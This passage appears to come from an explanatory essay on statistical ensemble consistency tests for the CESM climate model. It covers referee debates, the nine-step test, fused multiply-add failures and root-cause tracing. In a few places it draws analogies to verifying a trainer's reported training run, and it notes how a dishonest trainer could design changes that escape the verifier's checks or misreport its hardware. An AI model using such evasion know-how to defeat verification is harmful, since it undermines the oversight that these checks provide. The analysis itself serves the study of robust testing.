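To find out whether chance explained the result, Baker and colleagues repeated the test seven more times on each of Mira and Blue Waters, with three new runs each time. They also built three more ensembles of 151 runs on Yellowstone, one each with the PGI compiler, the GNU compiler, and the Intel compiler without optimization. That gave them eight tests per machine against each of four ensembles. The number of failing PCs depended on the compiler used for the ensemble, but some of the eight tests passed and some failed against every ensemble.

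Luck can't easily explain the repeated failures, because only about one test in 200 should have failed if the output from Mira and Blue Waters had followed the same distribution as the ensemble. The two machines must have differed from Yellowstone in some real way, just enough to put them near the cut-off. Baker and colleagues could not say what the difference was or whether it mattered. They acknowledged that the test may detect differences that don't matter for the climate, and that near the cut-off a bug is hard to tell from natural variability. A later explanation involved fused multiply-add instructions.

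Three more runs of the experiment used a higher level of compiler optimization on Yellowstone. Two versions of the Intel compiler passed with one failing PC each, but version 15 failed with 38. The same version had passed at the normal level, so the fault appeared only when the compiler rearranged the code more aggressively. Baker and colleagues didn't look for the line responsible, because they found it more productive to avoid that compiler in a program of CESM's size.

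### Faults the test caught in use

NCAR made the test part of its release process. When the output of a new development version of CESM no longer matches its predecessor's bit for bit, the developers must run the test on every supported machine and compiler. A failure holds up the release while they investigate.

The test had one of its first successes on Mira, before the narrow failures described above. A development version of CESM failed decisively on that machine and passed on all the others. The developers found in Mira's output that the atmosphere's energy balance was wrong, and eventually traced the error to the stochastic cloud generator, the code that uses random numbers to represent clouds too small for the grid. The generator gave wrong results only on big-endian machines, and Mira was the only big-endian machine in the group.

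A big-endian machine stores the most significant byte of a number first, so it stores the four-byte integer 1 as 00 00 00 01. A little-endian machine stores that byte last, as 01 00 00 00. The order usually does not affect a calculation, because each machine reads numbers back the way it wrote them. It can matter when a program picks out individual bytes or treats the stored digits of one kind of number as another kind. The same bug probably appears in NERSC's *New features in CAM-5.4*, a copy of the atmosphere model's release notes hosted by a US supercomputing centre, which lists a fix for biased results from the radiation code on big-endian machines.

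This success doesn't count as evidence for the decision rule, because the team was still using an early version of the test without PCs. As the manuscript attached to *Response to review RC C926* explains, that version compared runs at every grid point. For a variable with value xᵢ at point i, it calculated

Zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

RMSZ = √[ (1/N) Σ Zᵢ² ]

where mᵢ and σᵢ are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation at that point, and N is the number of points. An honest run should score close to 1, because its values will typically lie about one standard deviation from the mean. The team later based the decision on global averages alone, expecting the grid-point scores to provide similar information. The Mira bug persuaded them that ensemble testing was worth developing further.

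The finished test proved useful when NCAR replaced version 4 of its sea-ice code, CICE, with version 5, a change that was not supposed to affect the simulated climate. With the old code, the model had passed under three compilers, with no more than one failing PC. With the new code, it failed under all three, with 19, 20 and 19 failing PCs. It also failed on every other supported machine, which suggested that the problem was in the code rather than in a particular computer, the reverse of the pattern on Mira.

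The test runs the sea-ice code in "prescribed mode", in which the ice extent is fixed in advance and the code calculates only heat exchange and related processes. The developers had tested the new version on its own before adding it to CESM, but those tests had missed faults in this mode. After the failures, they corrected several errors and adjusted some tuning parameters. The case also shows that atmospheric output can reveal a fault elsewhere in the model if the fault affects the atmosphere within a year.

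Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development*, say that it is hard to find a real error that the method doesn't catch. That assessment draws on almost a decade of use and on later versions of the test. Still, developers investigate failures much more thoroughly than passes, so they would be slow to discover an error that the test had missed.

### The referees' objections

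*Geoscientific Model Development* published the paper's reviews as well as the paper. Anonymous Referee #1, in *Interactive comment on “A new ensemble-based consistency test”* (2015), asked why the method needed principal components (PCs) at all, since 50 PCs miss some of the changes in output that the original variables would capture. The referee also thought the cut-off of three failing PCs was arbitrary, and suggested using all 120 and adding up the share of the variance that belonged to the failing ones. That would give the most weight to the leading PCs, which the referee presumed to be the dominant features of the climate.

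In *Response to review RC C926*, Baker and her co-authors defended the use of principal components with the A-to-Z example and the need for a known false positive rate. They did not consider the leading components more important, since some code errors had left those unaffected. They also wrote that the first 50 represented nearly all of the variance, so using the rest might bring no benefit.

The referee found this circular and asked why the test left out 70 of the small PCs if small PCs matter. According to the *Review of “A new ensemble-based consistency test”* (2015), the rule also has a serious gap if large PCs matter, because a configuration could pass even if the two largest PCs differed in all three runs. The referee suggested failing any configuration whose repeatedly failing PCs together accounted for more than, say, 5 per cent of the variance. On 14 August 2015 the editor asked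 Baker and colleagues for major revisions, and he accepted the new version ten days later.

*Response to Reviewer #1 (Report #2)* concedes that the figure of 50 was tuned to CESM and the chosen false positive rate. It argues that a change confined to the first two PCs is mathematically possible but extremely unlikely in practice, because every PC combines all 120 variables. As a reason not to favour the leading PCs, it cites a piece of code that the test had recently shown to be sensitive to fused multiply-add instructions. That code contributed little to the climate's overall variability, and most of the leading PCs had not failed.

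The authors' argument about weighting is better than the referee's. The variance of a PC measures how much correct runs differ from one another, and a bug won't necessarily show up where that variance is large. In the two-variable example, the warm, dry year stood out only on the PC that held 2.5 per cent of the variance, so it would have passed under the referee's 5 per cent rule.

The same example is a reason not to leave out 70 PCs, though. A change that breaks a close relationship between variables tends to appear in the PCs with the least variance, which the test discards. Each of the 50 PCs it keeps includes every variable, but the test will still miss the change if its effects cancel out in all 50. Using the smallest PCs is risky, however, because an ensemble with barely more runs than variables gives poor estimates of how much those PCs vary. If an estimate is too low, runs that should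 pass will fail. Molinari, Milroy and Hammerling (2018), in *A Statistical Investigation of the CESM Ensemble Consistency Testing Framework*, confirmed that estimates from small ensembles are unreliable and lead to more false positives.

The referee was also right that the rule can pass a configuration with two PCs far out of range. The test counts failures without regard to their size, so a PC 2.1 standard deviations out counts the same as one 40 out. Two PCs 40 standard deviations out in all three runs would be overwhelming evidence of a change, yet the configuration would pass. The authors replied that this wouldn't happen in practice, and none of their published experiments came close to it.

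Both referees worried about skewed distributions. Rainfall, for example, can't be negative, and the second referee's *Interactive comment* mentioned vertical air speeds in cumulus clouds. They objected to the grid-point scores, which by then played no part in the decision and which the authors eventually removed from the paper. Skew also matters for the limit of two standard deviations on each PC, which covers about 95 per cent of scores only if they are close to normal. Averages over a whole year and the whole globe are usually closer to normal than values at a single point, and the authors reported that most of their 120 variables were close to normal.

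### An ensemble that may not contain enough

Baker and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limitation. The test takes the reference ensemble as its standard of acceptable output, but they wrote that they might never be certain the ensemble captured every pattern consistent with the same climate. Their confidence in it rested partly on the experience and intuition of CESM's scientists, and partly on seeing trusted changes pass and deliberate changes fail. The test still relied on expert judgement, but experts now approved an ensemble once instead of judging every port.

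The false positive rate of 0.5 per cent therefore applies only to new runs of the accepted configuration, on Yellowstone with the Intel compiler. It doesn't give the chance that a correct port to another machine will fail. If the three failing machines had no faults, a third of the correct ports in the experiment failed. The low rate was meant partly as a safeguard in case the ensemble lacked some acceptable variation, but the more lenient cut-off this required only helps with small omissions.

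All 151 runs used the same compiled program on the same machine and differed only in a one-time change to the initial temperatures. A different compiler or processor changes the rounding at every time step, wherever it handles the code differently. The team had assumed that chaos would make the two kinds of disturbance statistically equivalent after a year, but the split results from Mira and Blue Waters gave them reason to doubt this.

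Adding runs from other compilers and machines would widen the acceptance region and prevent some false alarms, but it would also reduce the test's power. If one of the added configurations had an undiscovered fault, the test would then accept that fault in future. A follow-up paper, *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (2016), examines what the ensemble should contain. A verifier who re-runs a training segment also has to choose which configurations to include. Repeated runs on the verifier's own GPUs measure how much results vary on those GPUs, but the trainer may have used a different kind.

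## Shortening the test from a year to nine time steps

Run length also affects what an ensemble test can detect. When Baker and colleagues replaced 400-year simulations with one-year runs, some climate scientists doubted that a year was enough. Three years later, largely out of curiosity, Milroy and colleagues cut the runs to nine time steps, about five simulated hours.

An ensemble test can work even when small differences grow quickly, as long as a faulty run ends up outside the spread of the accepted ones. Most modellers had thought the first few time steps were useless for testing, because small differences grew so fast in version 5 of the atmosphere model. That growth had made the 1997 test unusable.

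### How far the runs spread in five hours

The accepted runs must differ enough that the test doesn't fail harmless changes, but not so much that they hide the effect of a bug. To find out how quickly a usable spread develops, Milroy and colleagues compared two runs that differed only by a temperature perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁴. At each time step, they calculated the global average of every variable and counted how many significant digits the two runs shared. Most variables already differed at step 0, and by step 10 nearly all agreed to only a few digits.

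They then made 31 runs of 45 steps, one unperturbed and 30 with different perturbations. Most variables reached a measurable but limited spread within about nine steps. Milroy (2018), in *Climate Model Quality Assurance through Consistency Testing and Error Source Identification*, plots three typical cases, in which the perturbed runs stayed within about 0.02 per cent of the unperturbed run for east–west wind, 1 per cent for low cloud and 10 per cent for the number of raindrops. The test standardizes the variables, so these differences in scale don't affect it.

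The ninth step was also a practical choice, because the model calculates some variables only at certain steps, and the ninth was the last such step among the first ten. In this version of CESM, the year-long test used 117 of the 134 standard output variables. Nine of the 117, all measures of aerosols, stayed constant for the first 45 steps, so the short test leaves them out and uses 108.

A referee objected that none of this proved nine was the right number, and suggested repeating the test at lengths from about six to 45 steps. Milroy (2017), in *Interactive comment on “Nine time steps”*, replied that the team had no evidence that a later step would make the test more accurate. An early step also shows the effects of a change before the model's feedbacks alter them. The team didn't add the comparison. Their experiments show that nine steps work, but not whether six or 20 would work better.

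Running fewer than nine steps would save little time. On Yellowstone, an average run took 96 seconds for one step, 110 seconds for nine and 118 seconds for 45, because starting the model and writing the output took up most of the time. For the same reason, a year-long run takes only about 70 times as much processor time as the nine-step run, even though its 17,520 half-hour steps are almost 2,000 times as many.

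### Values at one instant

The short test averages the values at the ninth time step over the globe but not over time, so it dilutes a brief or local disturbance less than the yearly test does.

In *HECT*, Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020) argue that the nine-step test still discards too much data. They count about 1.7 billion numbers in the output of a nine-step run, although that treats every variable as if it had values at 30 levels. The test uses only the last step, averages over the globe and then keeps only 50 principal components, so local differences may cancel out before the comparison.

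They propose training a classifier to tell new runs from accepted ones using much more detailed output. For each run X, the classifier estimates the probability r(X) that the run is a new one. If both kinds of run come from the same distribution, the output gives no clue, and r(X) should stay close to π, the share of new runs in the data. The test statistic is the average over all runs of

(r(X) − π)²

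A large value means the classifier has found a difference, and its estimates could also help developers see where on the globe the difference lies. However, the paper describes planned experiments and reports no results. In ordinary use, a developer also makes only three new runs, which would give a classifier little training data.

### The exhaustive failure rate and the 350-run ensemble

Three runs give a single pass or fail, which doesn't reveal how close the decision was. Because short runs are cheap, Milroy and colleagues usually made 30 and applied the test to every possible group of three:

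(30 × 29 × 28) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 4,060

The exhaustive failure rate is the share of these 4,060 tests that fail. It estimates the probability that a developer with only three runs would get a failure. For a harmless change, it should be near the false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, or about 20 failures. For a real change, it estimates the test's power.

Each run appears in 406 of the 4,060 tests, so one unusual run can affect a tenth of the results. A failure rate of a few per cent is therefore only weak evidence that something has changed.

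The team also used this measure to decide how many runs the reference ensemble needed. They made 801 runs with different perturbations, randomly chose some to form an ensemble, and drew 30 test runs from the rest. All 801 came from the same configuration, so every failure was a false alarm. For each of several ensemble sizes between 100 and 750, they drew 100 ensembles and tested 100 sets of 30 test runs against each one, for a total of 40.6 million three-run tests per size.

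They settled on an ensemble of 350 runs, the smallest size at which the median failure rate was below 0.5 per cent and the middle half of the rates fell within a narrow range. They gave no figure for "narrow", so the choice involved some judgement. The method also makes the largest ensembles look steadier than they are, because any two ensembles of 750 drawn from 801 runs share at least 699 of them.

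An ensemble of 350 short runs takes about as much computation as five simulated years, compared with 151 simulated years for the 2015 ensemble. This makes it practical for developers to build a new ensemble when they want to test changes to the model's physics.

### Where the short and yearly tests agree

Milroy and colleagues first tried 13 changes that should have affected only rounding, including different compilers, moves to other machines and small edits to the code. All 13 passed both tests. In the short test, 12 had exhaustive failure rates of 0.7 per cent or less, and the 13th, a port to NCAR's newer supercomputer Cheyenne, had 2.1 per cent. Runs on Cheyenne and a second machine failed both tests when they used fused multiply-add instructions.

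The team then repeated the 2015 experiments with altered settings. All 11 changes failed all 4,060 short tests, and the year-long test gave the same result for every change except the one to horizontal diffusion.

The short test also detected changes in the land model, which exchanges data with the atmosphere every half hour. The exhaustive failure rate was 100 per cent when the team lowered the carbon dioxide concentration used by the land model from 367 to 280 parts per million, when they switched on the carbon–nitrogen cycle, and when they started the land model without its usual initial data. Turning off heating and air conditioning in cities affected the atmosphere too little for either test to detect. The short test's failure rate was only 0.1 per cent, and the yearly test also passed the change. The team had expected this, since cities cover less than 1 per cent of the land.

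### Where they disagree

When the two tests gave different results, the team made 30 year-long runs and 30 short ones to compare the exhaustive failure rates.

| Change | Nine steps | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 99.4% | 4.7% |
| Different time-stepping method for air motion | 100% | 2.5% |
| Less frequent calculation of how wind carries moisture and other substances | 100% | 1.8% |
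| Horizontal diffusion lowered by 10 per cent | 100% | 33.0% |
| Bare glacier ice made completely dark | 96.3% | 12.8% |
| Surface reflectivity set to zero north of 57° N | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Faster drainage of deep soil | 0.1% | 30.7% |

Milroy and colleagues replaced the radiation code's usual random number generator with the Mersenne Twister, which CESM also supports. After nine steps, variables such as cloud cover followed a different distribution. Over a year the effect mostly averaged out. The team had hoped for this, because the choice of generator shouldn't affect the climate. The short test had detected a real change in the output, but one that didn't matter for the model's purpose. A verifier could face the same problem if its software generates random numbers differently from the trainer's.

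The two changes to the treatment of air motion gave similar results. Both changes affect small, fast waves in the atmosphere, which influence the weather over a few hours but have little effect on a yearly average.

The diffusion change, which had unexpectedly passed in 2015, failed the short test every time but failed the year-long test only 33 per cent of the time. That lower rate largely explains the 2015 result, because a developer making three year-long runs would get a pass about two times in three.

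The result for glacier ice surprised the team, who had expected the change to pass both tests. They had reduced the reflectivity of bare ice to zero, from 0.80 for visible light and 0.55 for near-infrared. The change affected only sunlit glacier cells that were not fully covered by snow, which made up 0.36 per cent of the grid. Many northern glaciers were in darkness because the runs start on 1 January.

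To see how the short test had detected so small a change, they compared all 108 variables and found four that stood out, all measures of sunlight under clear skies. For three of them, the values from the altered runs didn't overlap with those from the accepted runs. Darker ice absorbs more light, so the global average of absorbed sunlight rose slightly. In the plots in Milroy's thesis, all values at the ninth step lie within about 0.01 per cent of the unperturbed run. After a year, values of the same variables differ from it by up to about 0.25 per cent.

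Whether the test detects a shift depends on the shift's size relative to the ensemble's spread. Suppose a change raises absorbed sunlight by 0.005 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.001 per cent, the shift is five standard deviations and easy to see. If the standard deviation is 0.05 per cent, the same shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation. After a few hours, the accepted runs were still so close together that a tiny shift stood out. By the end of a year, their spread was much larger, and feedbacks had changed the effect of the dark ice differently in different places.

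### Two changes built to escape the short test

Milroy and colleagues also looked for changes that would pass the short test but fail the yearly one. They asked climate scientists and CESM's software engineers for ideas and tried many modifications, but none of the realistic suggestions had this effect. Eventually they designed two changes specifically to escape detection.

One set the reflectivity, or albedo, of the surface to zero north of 57° N. The sunlight that a surface absorbs is

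absorbed sunlight = (1 − albedo) × incoming sunlight

Albedo has no effect without sunlight, and this region receives almost none during the first five hours of 1 January. In summer it has nearly constant daylight, and the change makes snow and ice absorb all the sunlight instead of reflecting most of it. The change failed about four of the 4,060 short tests, compared with 41.6 per cent of the yearly ones.

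The darkened glaciers covered a far smaller area, but the short test detected the darkening because they were in sunlight. Starting some runs in July would probably have exposed the Arctic change. The ten-minute test of Wan and colleagues is less likely to miss changes that depend on the season, since its 12 starting states come from different months.

The other change was a 10,000-fold increase, from 0.0055 to 55, in a coefficient that controls how fast water drains from the soil. After nine steps the effects had reached only the deep soil layers. Over the following months they spread upwards and altered the exchanges between the land and the air. UCAR's faulty ocean model had similarly passed the 1997 test because its error took too long to reach the atmosphere.

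Even the yearly test wasn't reliable here. With three year-long runs, the Arctic change would have passed 58 per cent of the time and the drainage change 69 per cent. Adding the short test would hardly have improved the chance of catching either. Milroy and colleagues suggest that a change this slow can escape both tests because the yearly average includes the early period before the change took effect. Thirty year-long runs would have been much more informative, because the Arctic change's failure rate of 41.6 per cent is about 80 times what the accepted configuration should give.

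A short run can also miss a bug because the model hasn't yet executed the code that contains it. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an advantage once a test has failed, because developers have less code to search. Excluding code that the model had not executed by the second time step reduced the number of subprograms to examine by about 60 per cent. Some of the excluded subprograms might never run in that configuration, but a nine-step test can't find a bug in one that first runs in the second week.

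The referee doubted that changes of this kind were as artificial as the team claimed, since scientists might alter the land surface at a few grid points or turn a few ocean cells into land. The referee also thought it risky to tell users that a pass made further testing unnecessary. Milroy replied by repeating that the two tests had given the same result for the realistic changes the team had tried, but he agreed that researchers could consider using both tests for important applications. The published paper allows for this but still says that no further testing is needed after a pass.

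For accidental faults, the unsuccessful search is reasonable evidence in the team's favour, although they don't say how many changes they tried. It is much less reassuring about deliberate faults, because the team did evade the test when they set out to, by choosing one process that was inactive during the test and another that was too slow to affect the measured variables in time. A dishonest trainer could look for a change that has no measurable effect within the segment a verifier re-runs.

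### Using the two tests together

Milroy and colleagues recommend starting with the short test. If the new configuration passes, the developer normally stops there. If it fails unexpectedly, the developer makes three year-long runs and applies the yearly test, and a second failure confirms the first.

A pass on the yearly test is harder to interpret. The change may not matter for the climate, like the new random number generator, or it may need more than a year to show its full effect, as the team expected of the lower diffusion. The tests can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to understand what the change does. Thirty runs of a year each would help, since the new generator had a failure rate of 4.7 per cent on the yearly test and the lower diffusion 33.0 per cent, but with only three runs both would usually pass.

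This order saves computing time and lets developers deal with false alarms from the short test, but it provides no second check on a mistaken pass. Both of the changes designed to escape detection would almost always have passed the short test, in which case the developer would not have run the yearly one.

NCAR adopted the method, and CESM's *Python Tools* page lists the short test among the official tools for checking ports. In 2023, Hammerling and colleagues also recommended using it by default, and said one run takes about a minute and a half. The number of runs and the time step have changed for newer versions of the model. The documentation for pyCECT, the software that performs the tests, includes an example for a later atmosphere model that uses 1,800 runs and output from the seventh step. Price-Broncucia and colleagues have since developed a general procedure for choosing the run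 length.

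## Fused multiply-add: a legitimate hardware feature that fails the test

The narrow failures on Mira in 2015 came from the fused multiply-add (FMA), which calculates a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. This is usually more accurate than using separate multiply and add instructions. But climate models that use FMA have repeatedly failed the consistency tests, while models run with a different compiler or processor have mostly passed.

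### One rounding instead of two

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201, so the exact answer is 0.0001. With separate instructions, the computer rounds the product before it subtracts. With an FMA, it subtracts from the full product and rounds only at the end:

separate: 1.02 − 1.02 = 0

fused: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001

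More generally, if each rounding introduces a small relative error ε (at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision), the two methods give

separate: [ab(1 + ε₁) + c](1 + ε₂)

fused: (ab + c)(1 + ε₃)

The separate calculation has an extra error of about abε₁. This normally affects only the last digit or so, but when c nearly cancels ab, the error can be as large as the answer, as it was in the example.

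FMA can also make a result worse. A program that calculates a × a − b × b should get zero when a and b are equal. With separate instructions it does, because both squares round to the same number. A compiler that uses FMA may round b × b first and then fuse the other multiplication with the subtraction. If a and b are both 1.01, the result is 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001 instead of zero. If the next line of code checks whether the result is greater than zero, the program will take a different branch.

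### Was the ensemble too narrow?

Nobody suspected FMA at first. In *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations*, Milroy and five co-authors began by checking whether the reference ensemble left out some acceptable variation.

They made five small edits to the atmosphere model, of the kind programmers make for style or speed. Two rearranged a formula. One replaced repeated divisions by a number with multiplications by its reciprocal. Another changed the order in which the model added data from neighbouring patches of the grid. The last used single precision to calculate the saturation vapour pressure of water, which determines when air can hold no more moisture. None of the edits should have changed the simulated climate.

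The team did 30 one-year runs of the model with each edit and calculated the exhaustive failure rates using three ensembles of 151 runs. Each ensemble was made on Yellowstone with a different compiler (Intel, GNU or PGI). If the ensembles had contained enough variation, about 0.5 per cent of the tests would have failed. The actual rates were roughly ten times as high and differed between ensembles.

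Runs built with one compiler also failed too often against an ensemble built with another, although CESM supported all three compilers. Baker and colleagues had not noticed this in 2015 because they had tested only one group of three runs from each alternative compiler. A configuration with a failure rate of 5 per cent passes such a test 19 times out of 20.

The team then built ensembles with equal numbers of runs from each of the three compilers. With 150 runs, the test still failed harmless edits too often. With 453, the failure rates for all five edits were close to 0.5 per cent. Ensembles of 300 did nearly as well, and the team recommended using either 300 or 453 runs.

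These experiments do not separate the effect of mixing compilers from that of having more runs. The team had only 181 runs per compiler, so they couldn't test a single-compiler ensemble of 300 or 453. The mixed ensembles of 150 show that mixing alone was not enough. A larger ensemble alone might have been enough, at least for shorter runs. The 350-run ensemble for the nine-step test came from a single configuration, yet Milroy and colleagues found that the other compilers and the five edits all passed against it.

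### Tracing the failures on Mira

The team used the 453-run ensembles to retest the machines that had failed in 2015. Edison, which had passed, had a failure rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for Mira and 25.4 per cent for Blue Waters, so a lack of variation between compilers could not explain the failures on Mira and Blue Waters. The team concentrated on Mira, where scientists were about to run an experiment with CESM.

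Because the failing principal components did not show which variables were responsible, the team removed one variable at a time, recalculated the principal components and repeated the exhaustive test. A large fall in the failure rate meant the removed variable had contributed to the problem. Six variables stood out, and removing all of them cut Mira's failure rate to about a fifth.

Climate scientists recognized that four of the six depended heavily on the Morrison–Gettelman microphysics, the part of the atmosphere model that calculates how cloud droplets and ice crystals form, grow and fall. The team used a tool called KGen to extract this code into a small standalone program. They could then run it on Mira and Yellowstone and compare its internal variables directly, without running the rest of the chaotic atmosphere model.

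Some variables differed much more than others. After reading the lines that calculated those variables, the team suspected FMA and disabled it in Mira's compiler. The values from the extracted code then agreed with Yellowstone's. When the team disabled FMA throughout CESM, Mira's failure rate fell from 11.9 to 0.7 per cent. Milroy does not report whether FMA also explained the failures on Blue Waters, which had a higher failure rate than Mira.

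The search took several months. Hammerling and colleagues put the number of people involved at more than ten and called it a "major headache".

### The same failure on other machines

Later tests on other machines, some with the nine-step method and one with a different atmosphere model, gave a much clearer result than the tests on Mira.

| Machine | Model and length of run | Failure rate with FMA | Failure rate without FMA |
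|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | CESM, one year | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Cheyenne | CESM, nine steps | 92.2% | 2.1% |
| Summit (University of Colorado) | CESM, nine steps | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Derecho | MPAS-A, short run | 88.37% | 0.10% |

The Cheyenne and Summit figures come from Milroy and colleagues, and those for Derecho, a newer NCAR machine, come from Price-Broncucia and colleagues. On Cheyenne, Milroy's team switched AVX2, a set of processor instructions, on and off. Turning on AVX2 activates FMA but can change other things too, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate FMA. On Summit, they changed only FMA. The result for MPAS-A, a separate global atmosphere model, makes it unlikely that the cause is specific to CESM's code.

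Unlike the switch of random number generator, FMA seems to have a lasting effect, since Cheyenne and Summit failed the yearly test as well. The team ran only one three-run test on each machine, though, so the size of the effect after a year is uncertain.

FMA and a new compiler both change the rounding at every time step, so it is not obvious why they should behave differently. Price-Broncucia, Baker and Duda took up this question in *The Fused Multiply-Add and Global Atmospheric Models* (2024) by examining how FMA affects the distributions of a model's output. They suggested further work that might eventually let developers use such optimizations with confidence. Describing how the distributions differ doesn't identify which operations cause the difference, or show whether that difference matters for the climate.

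One possible explanation is that most rounding differences are as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so their effects largely cancel in a global average. But if the code relies on a calculation such as a × a − b × b giving exactly zero, and FMA gives a small positive number instead, the error can make the program take the same wrong branch in thousands of grid cells. Cloud code has many thresholds of this kind. However, the Mira investigation ended once turning off FMA fixed the problem, and it did not identify a line that behaved this way.

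NCAR avoided the problem by leaving FMA off. In an online discussion among its staff, *CESM-LE integration* (Long, Baker and colleagues, 2020), participants recalled that the software group had probably enabled AVX2 early in the move to Cheyenne and turned it off when it caused trouble with the consistency test. One participant, Michael Levy, checked whether an older version of the model was using FMA by comparing a one-month run on the default settings with another that explicitly disabled FMA. The outputs were identical bit for bit, so FMA had already been off.

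### Which variation belongs in the ensemble?

The 2016 team treated an edit as harmless if it changed few lines, was mathematically equivalent to the original and was numerically stable. They also accepted any compiler that CESM supported. FMA seems to qualify by the same reasoning, since it calculates the same formula, usually more accurately. But the team described turning FMA off as correcting the problem, and did not add runs with FMA to the ensemble.

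Yellowstone's older Intel processors had no FMA instruction, so an ensemble built there could not include its effects, whatever the compiler. If NCAR had built its first ensemble on a machine that used FMA, machines that didn't use it would presumably have failed the test. The choice of reference machine therefore partly determined which hardware looked faulty.

A verifier whose GPUs differ from the trainer's has the same problem. If the two chips round in systematically different ways, an honest report could fail about as often as a false one. Adding runs from the trainer's type of chip to the ensemble would help, but it would somewhat reduce the test's statistical power.

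A simple example shows how large that cost can be. Suppose that FMA raises the average score on one principal component by four standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. If half the runs in the ensemble use FMA and half don't, the combined standard deviation is

√(1 + 2²) ≈ 2.24

times the original, because each group's average is two standard deviations from the overall mean. The acceptance region used to run from −2 to 2. It now runs from about −2.5 to 6.5, in the original units.

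Honest runs of both kinds will nearly always fall inside this region. But suppose a bug also raises the score by four standard deviations in runs without FMA. About 98 per cent of the faulty runs would fall outside the original ensemble's region, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the combined ensemble. The combined region also covers the gap between the two groups, where honest runs of either kind are uncommon.

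A developer could avoid this by keeping separate ensembles for runs with and without FMA, and requiring new runs to match one of them. That would double the computation needed to build the reference, and give a faulty configuration two chances to pass. If the developer knows which instructions the new runs used, it can compare them with only the matching ensemble, which removes the extra chance. A verifier would have to find out what hardware the trainer used, and a dishonest trainer might misreport it.

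Adding the other compilers to CESM's ensemble seems to have reduced the test's power only slightly. With 300 runs from three compilers, the yearly test still detected the same altered settings as in 2015, although a loss of power to detect smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. The addition tripled the computation, from 151 year-long runs to 453.

Whatever the size of the ensemble, someone still has to decide which configurations are acceptable. For FMA, that would mean showing that its effect on the simulated climate is unimportant, or finding the code responsible and making it less sensitive.

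### Searching the code for the cause

After the experience with Mira, the team wanted a faster way to trace a failed test to the responsible code. A verifier would need something similar to locate a disputed operation in a neural network. In *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, Milroy and colleagues describe a method that starts with a failure of the nine-step test and gradually narrows down the code to search.

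CESM has about 2,400 modules, or files of related code, but the configuration under study used only about 820. The first reduction removed the unused modules and any code that had not run by the second time step, cutting the search from about 1.5 million lines to 660,000.

Next, they look for the output variables that the change affected most. Comparing one new run with one accepted run rarely helps, because all the variables usually differ from the start, so they compare groups of runs in two ways. One method standardizes each variable, keeps those whose interquartile ranges don't overlap between the two groups, and ranks them by the distance between the medians. This often leaves too many variables.

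The other way uses the lasso, a statistical method that tries to tell new runs from accepted ones with as few variables as possible. It gives each variable j a weight wⱼ and chooses the weights that minimize

prediction error + penalty × Σ|wⱼ|

A larger penalty pushes more of the weights to zero. The team usually adjusted it until about five variables remained.

They then turn the source code into a graph in which each variable is a point and each assignment adds arrows from the variables it uses to the variable it sets. The statement c = a × b, for example, adds one arrow from a to c and another from b to c. The full graph has about 100,000 points and 170,000 arrows. They start from the affected output variables, follow the arrows backwards, and keep only the variables that could have influenced those outputs. They ignore the conditions in "if" statements, so some of the paths may never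 be used in an actual run.

This usually leaves several thousand variables, and recording all their values during a run would be expensive. The method divides them into communities, groups with many connections inside and few to the rest of the graph. Within each community, it looks for variables that a fault is likely to reach, using a score called eigenvector centrality:

xᵢ = (1/κ) Σ xⱼ

The sum covers every variable j with an arrow pointing to i, and κ is a constant calculated from the whole graph. A variable scores highly if other high-scoring variables feed into it.

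A developer would record the values of the ten or so highest-scoring variables in each community, in both an accepted run and a new one. If any differed between the runs, the cause would probably be among the variables that feed into those. If none differed, the developer could rule out everything that feeds into the recorded variables. Repeating this should eventually leave a piece of code small enough to read.

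The team tried the method on six changes. They made five of them deliberately, and the sixth was turning on AVX2.

| Change | Variables left after tracing back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in one output variable (0.20 → 2.00) | 14 | Fault among the 14 |
| Wrong array index for vertical air motion | 628 | Fault among the variables chosen for recording |
| Different random number generator | 4,509 | Narrowed to a small group on the second pass |
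| Wrong digit in the vapour pressure formula | 4,243 | Narrowed to one large community, then stalled |
| Error in the calculation of air pressure | 5,999 | Separated air-motion code from other processes, then stalled |
| AVX2 turned on, including FMA | 4,159 | Led to the cloud microphysics on the first pass |

The two searches stalled because the remaining variables were so closely connected that each could affect nearly all the recorded variables. To continue, the team would have needed to know which recorded variables differed most. Even the search for the random number generator was incomplete, because the variables selected by the lasso led to only one of the two radiation modules that used it.

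The AVX2 case was meant to show that the method could have shortened the Mira investigation. KGen had identified 42 variables in the microphysics code whose values changed noticeably with AVX2, and five of them were among the 4,159 left after tracing back. Four of those five ranked in the top 15 for centrality in their community. But the team had looked for affected variables only in the microphysics, where the earlier investigation had led them, so this comparison would not have revealed any problems FMA caused elsewhere.

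A more basic limitation is that the team never recorded the variables in a running model. They already knew where each fault was, so they used the graph to check whether its effects could reach the variables they would have recorded. A path on the graph shows that one variable can influence another, but the influence may be too small to notice, or the run may never use that path.

In a separate experiment, the team actually ran the model. They treated each module as a single point, ranked the modules by centrality, and turned AVX2 off in the top 50 of 561. They compared this with turning it off in other sets of 50 modules.

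| Where AVX2 was off | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92% |
| The 50 largest modules | 86% |
| 50 random modules (average of ten selections) | 83% |
| The 50 most central modules | 8% |
| Everywhere | 2% |

Turning off AVX2 in fewer than a tenth of the modules removed most of the failures, so the ranking had found places where the change in rounding mattered. Developers could use the ranking to keep the faster instructions in most of the model. However, the remaining failure rate of 8 per cent is still 16 times the intended false positive rate, and the ranking only narrows the source to 50 modules, without identifying the lines of code responsible.

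In November 2023, Hammerling and colleagues still listed the repeated narrowing as the next step to implement. They considered it much harder to find the cause of a failure than to detect one.

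## Setting the thresholds for a new model

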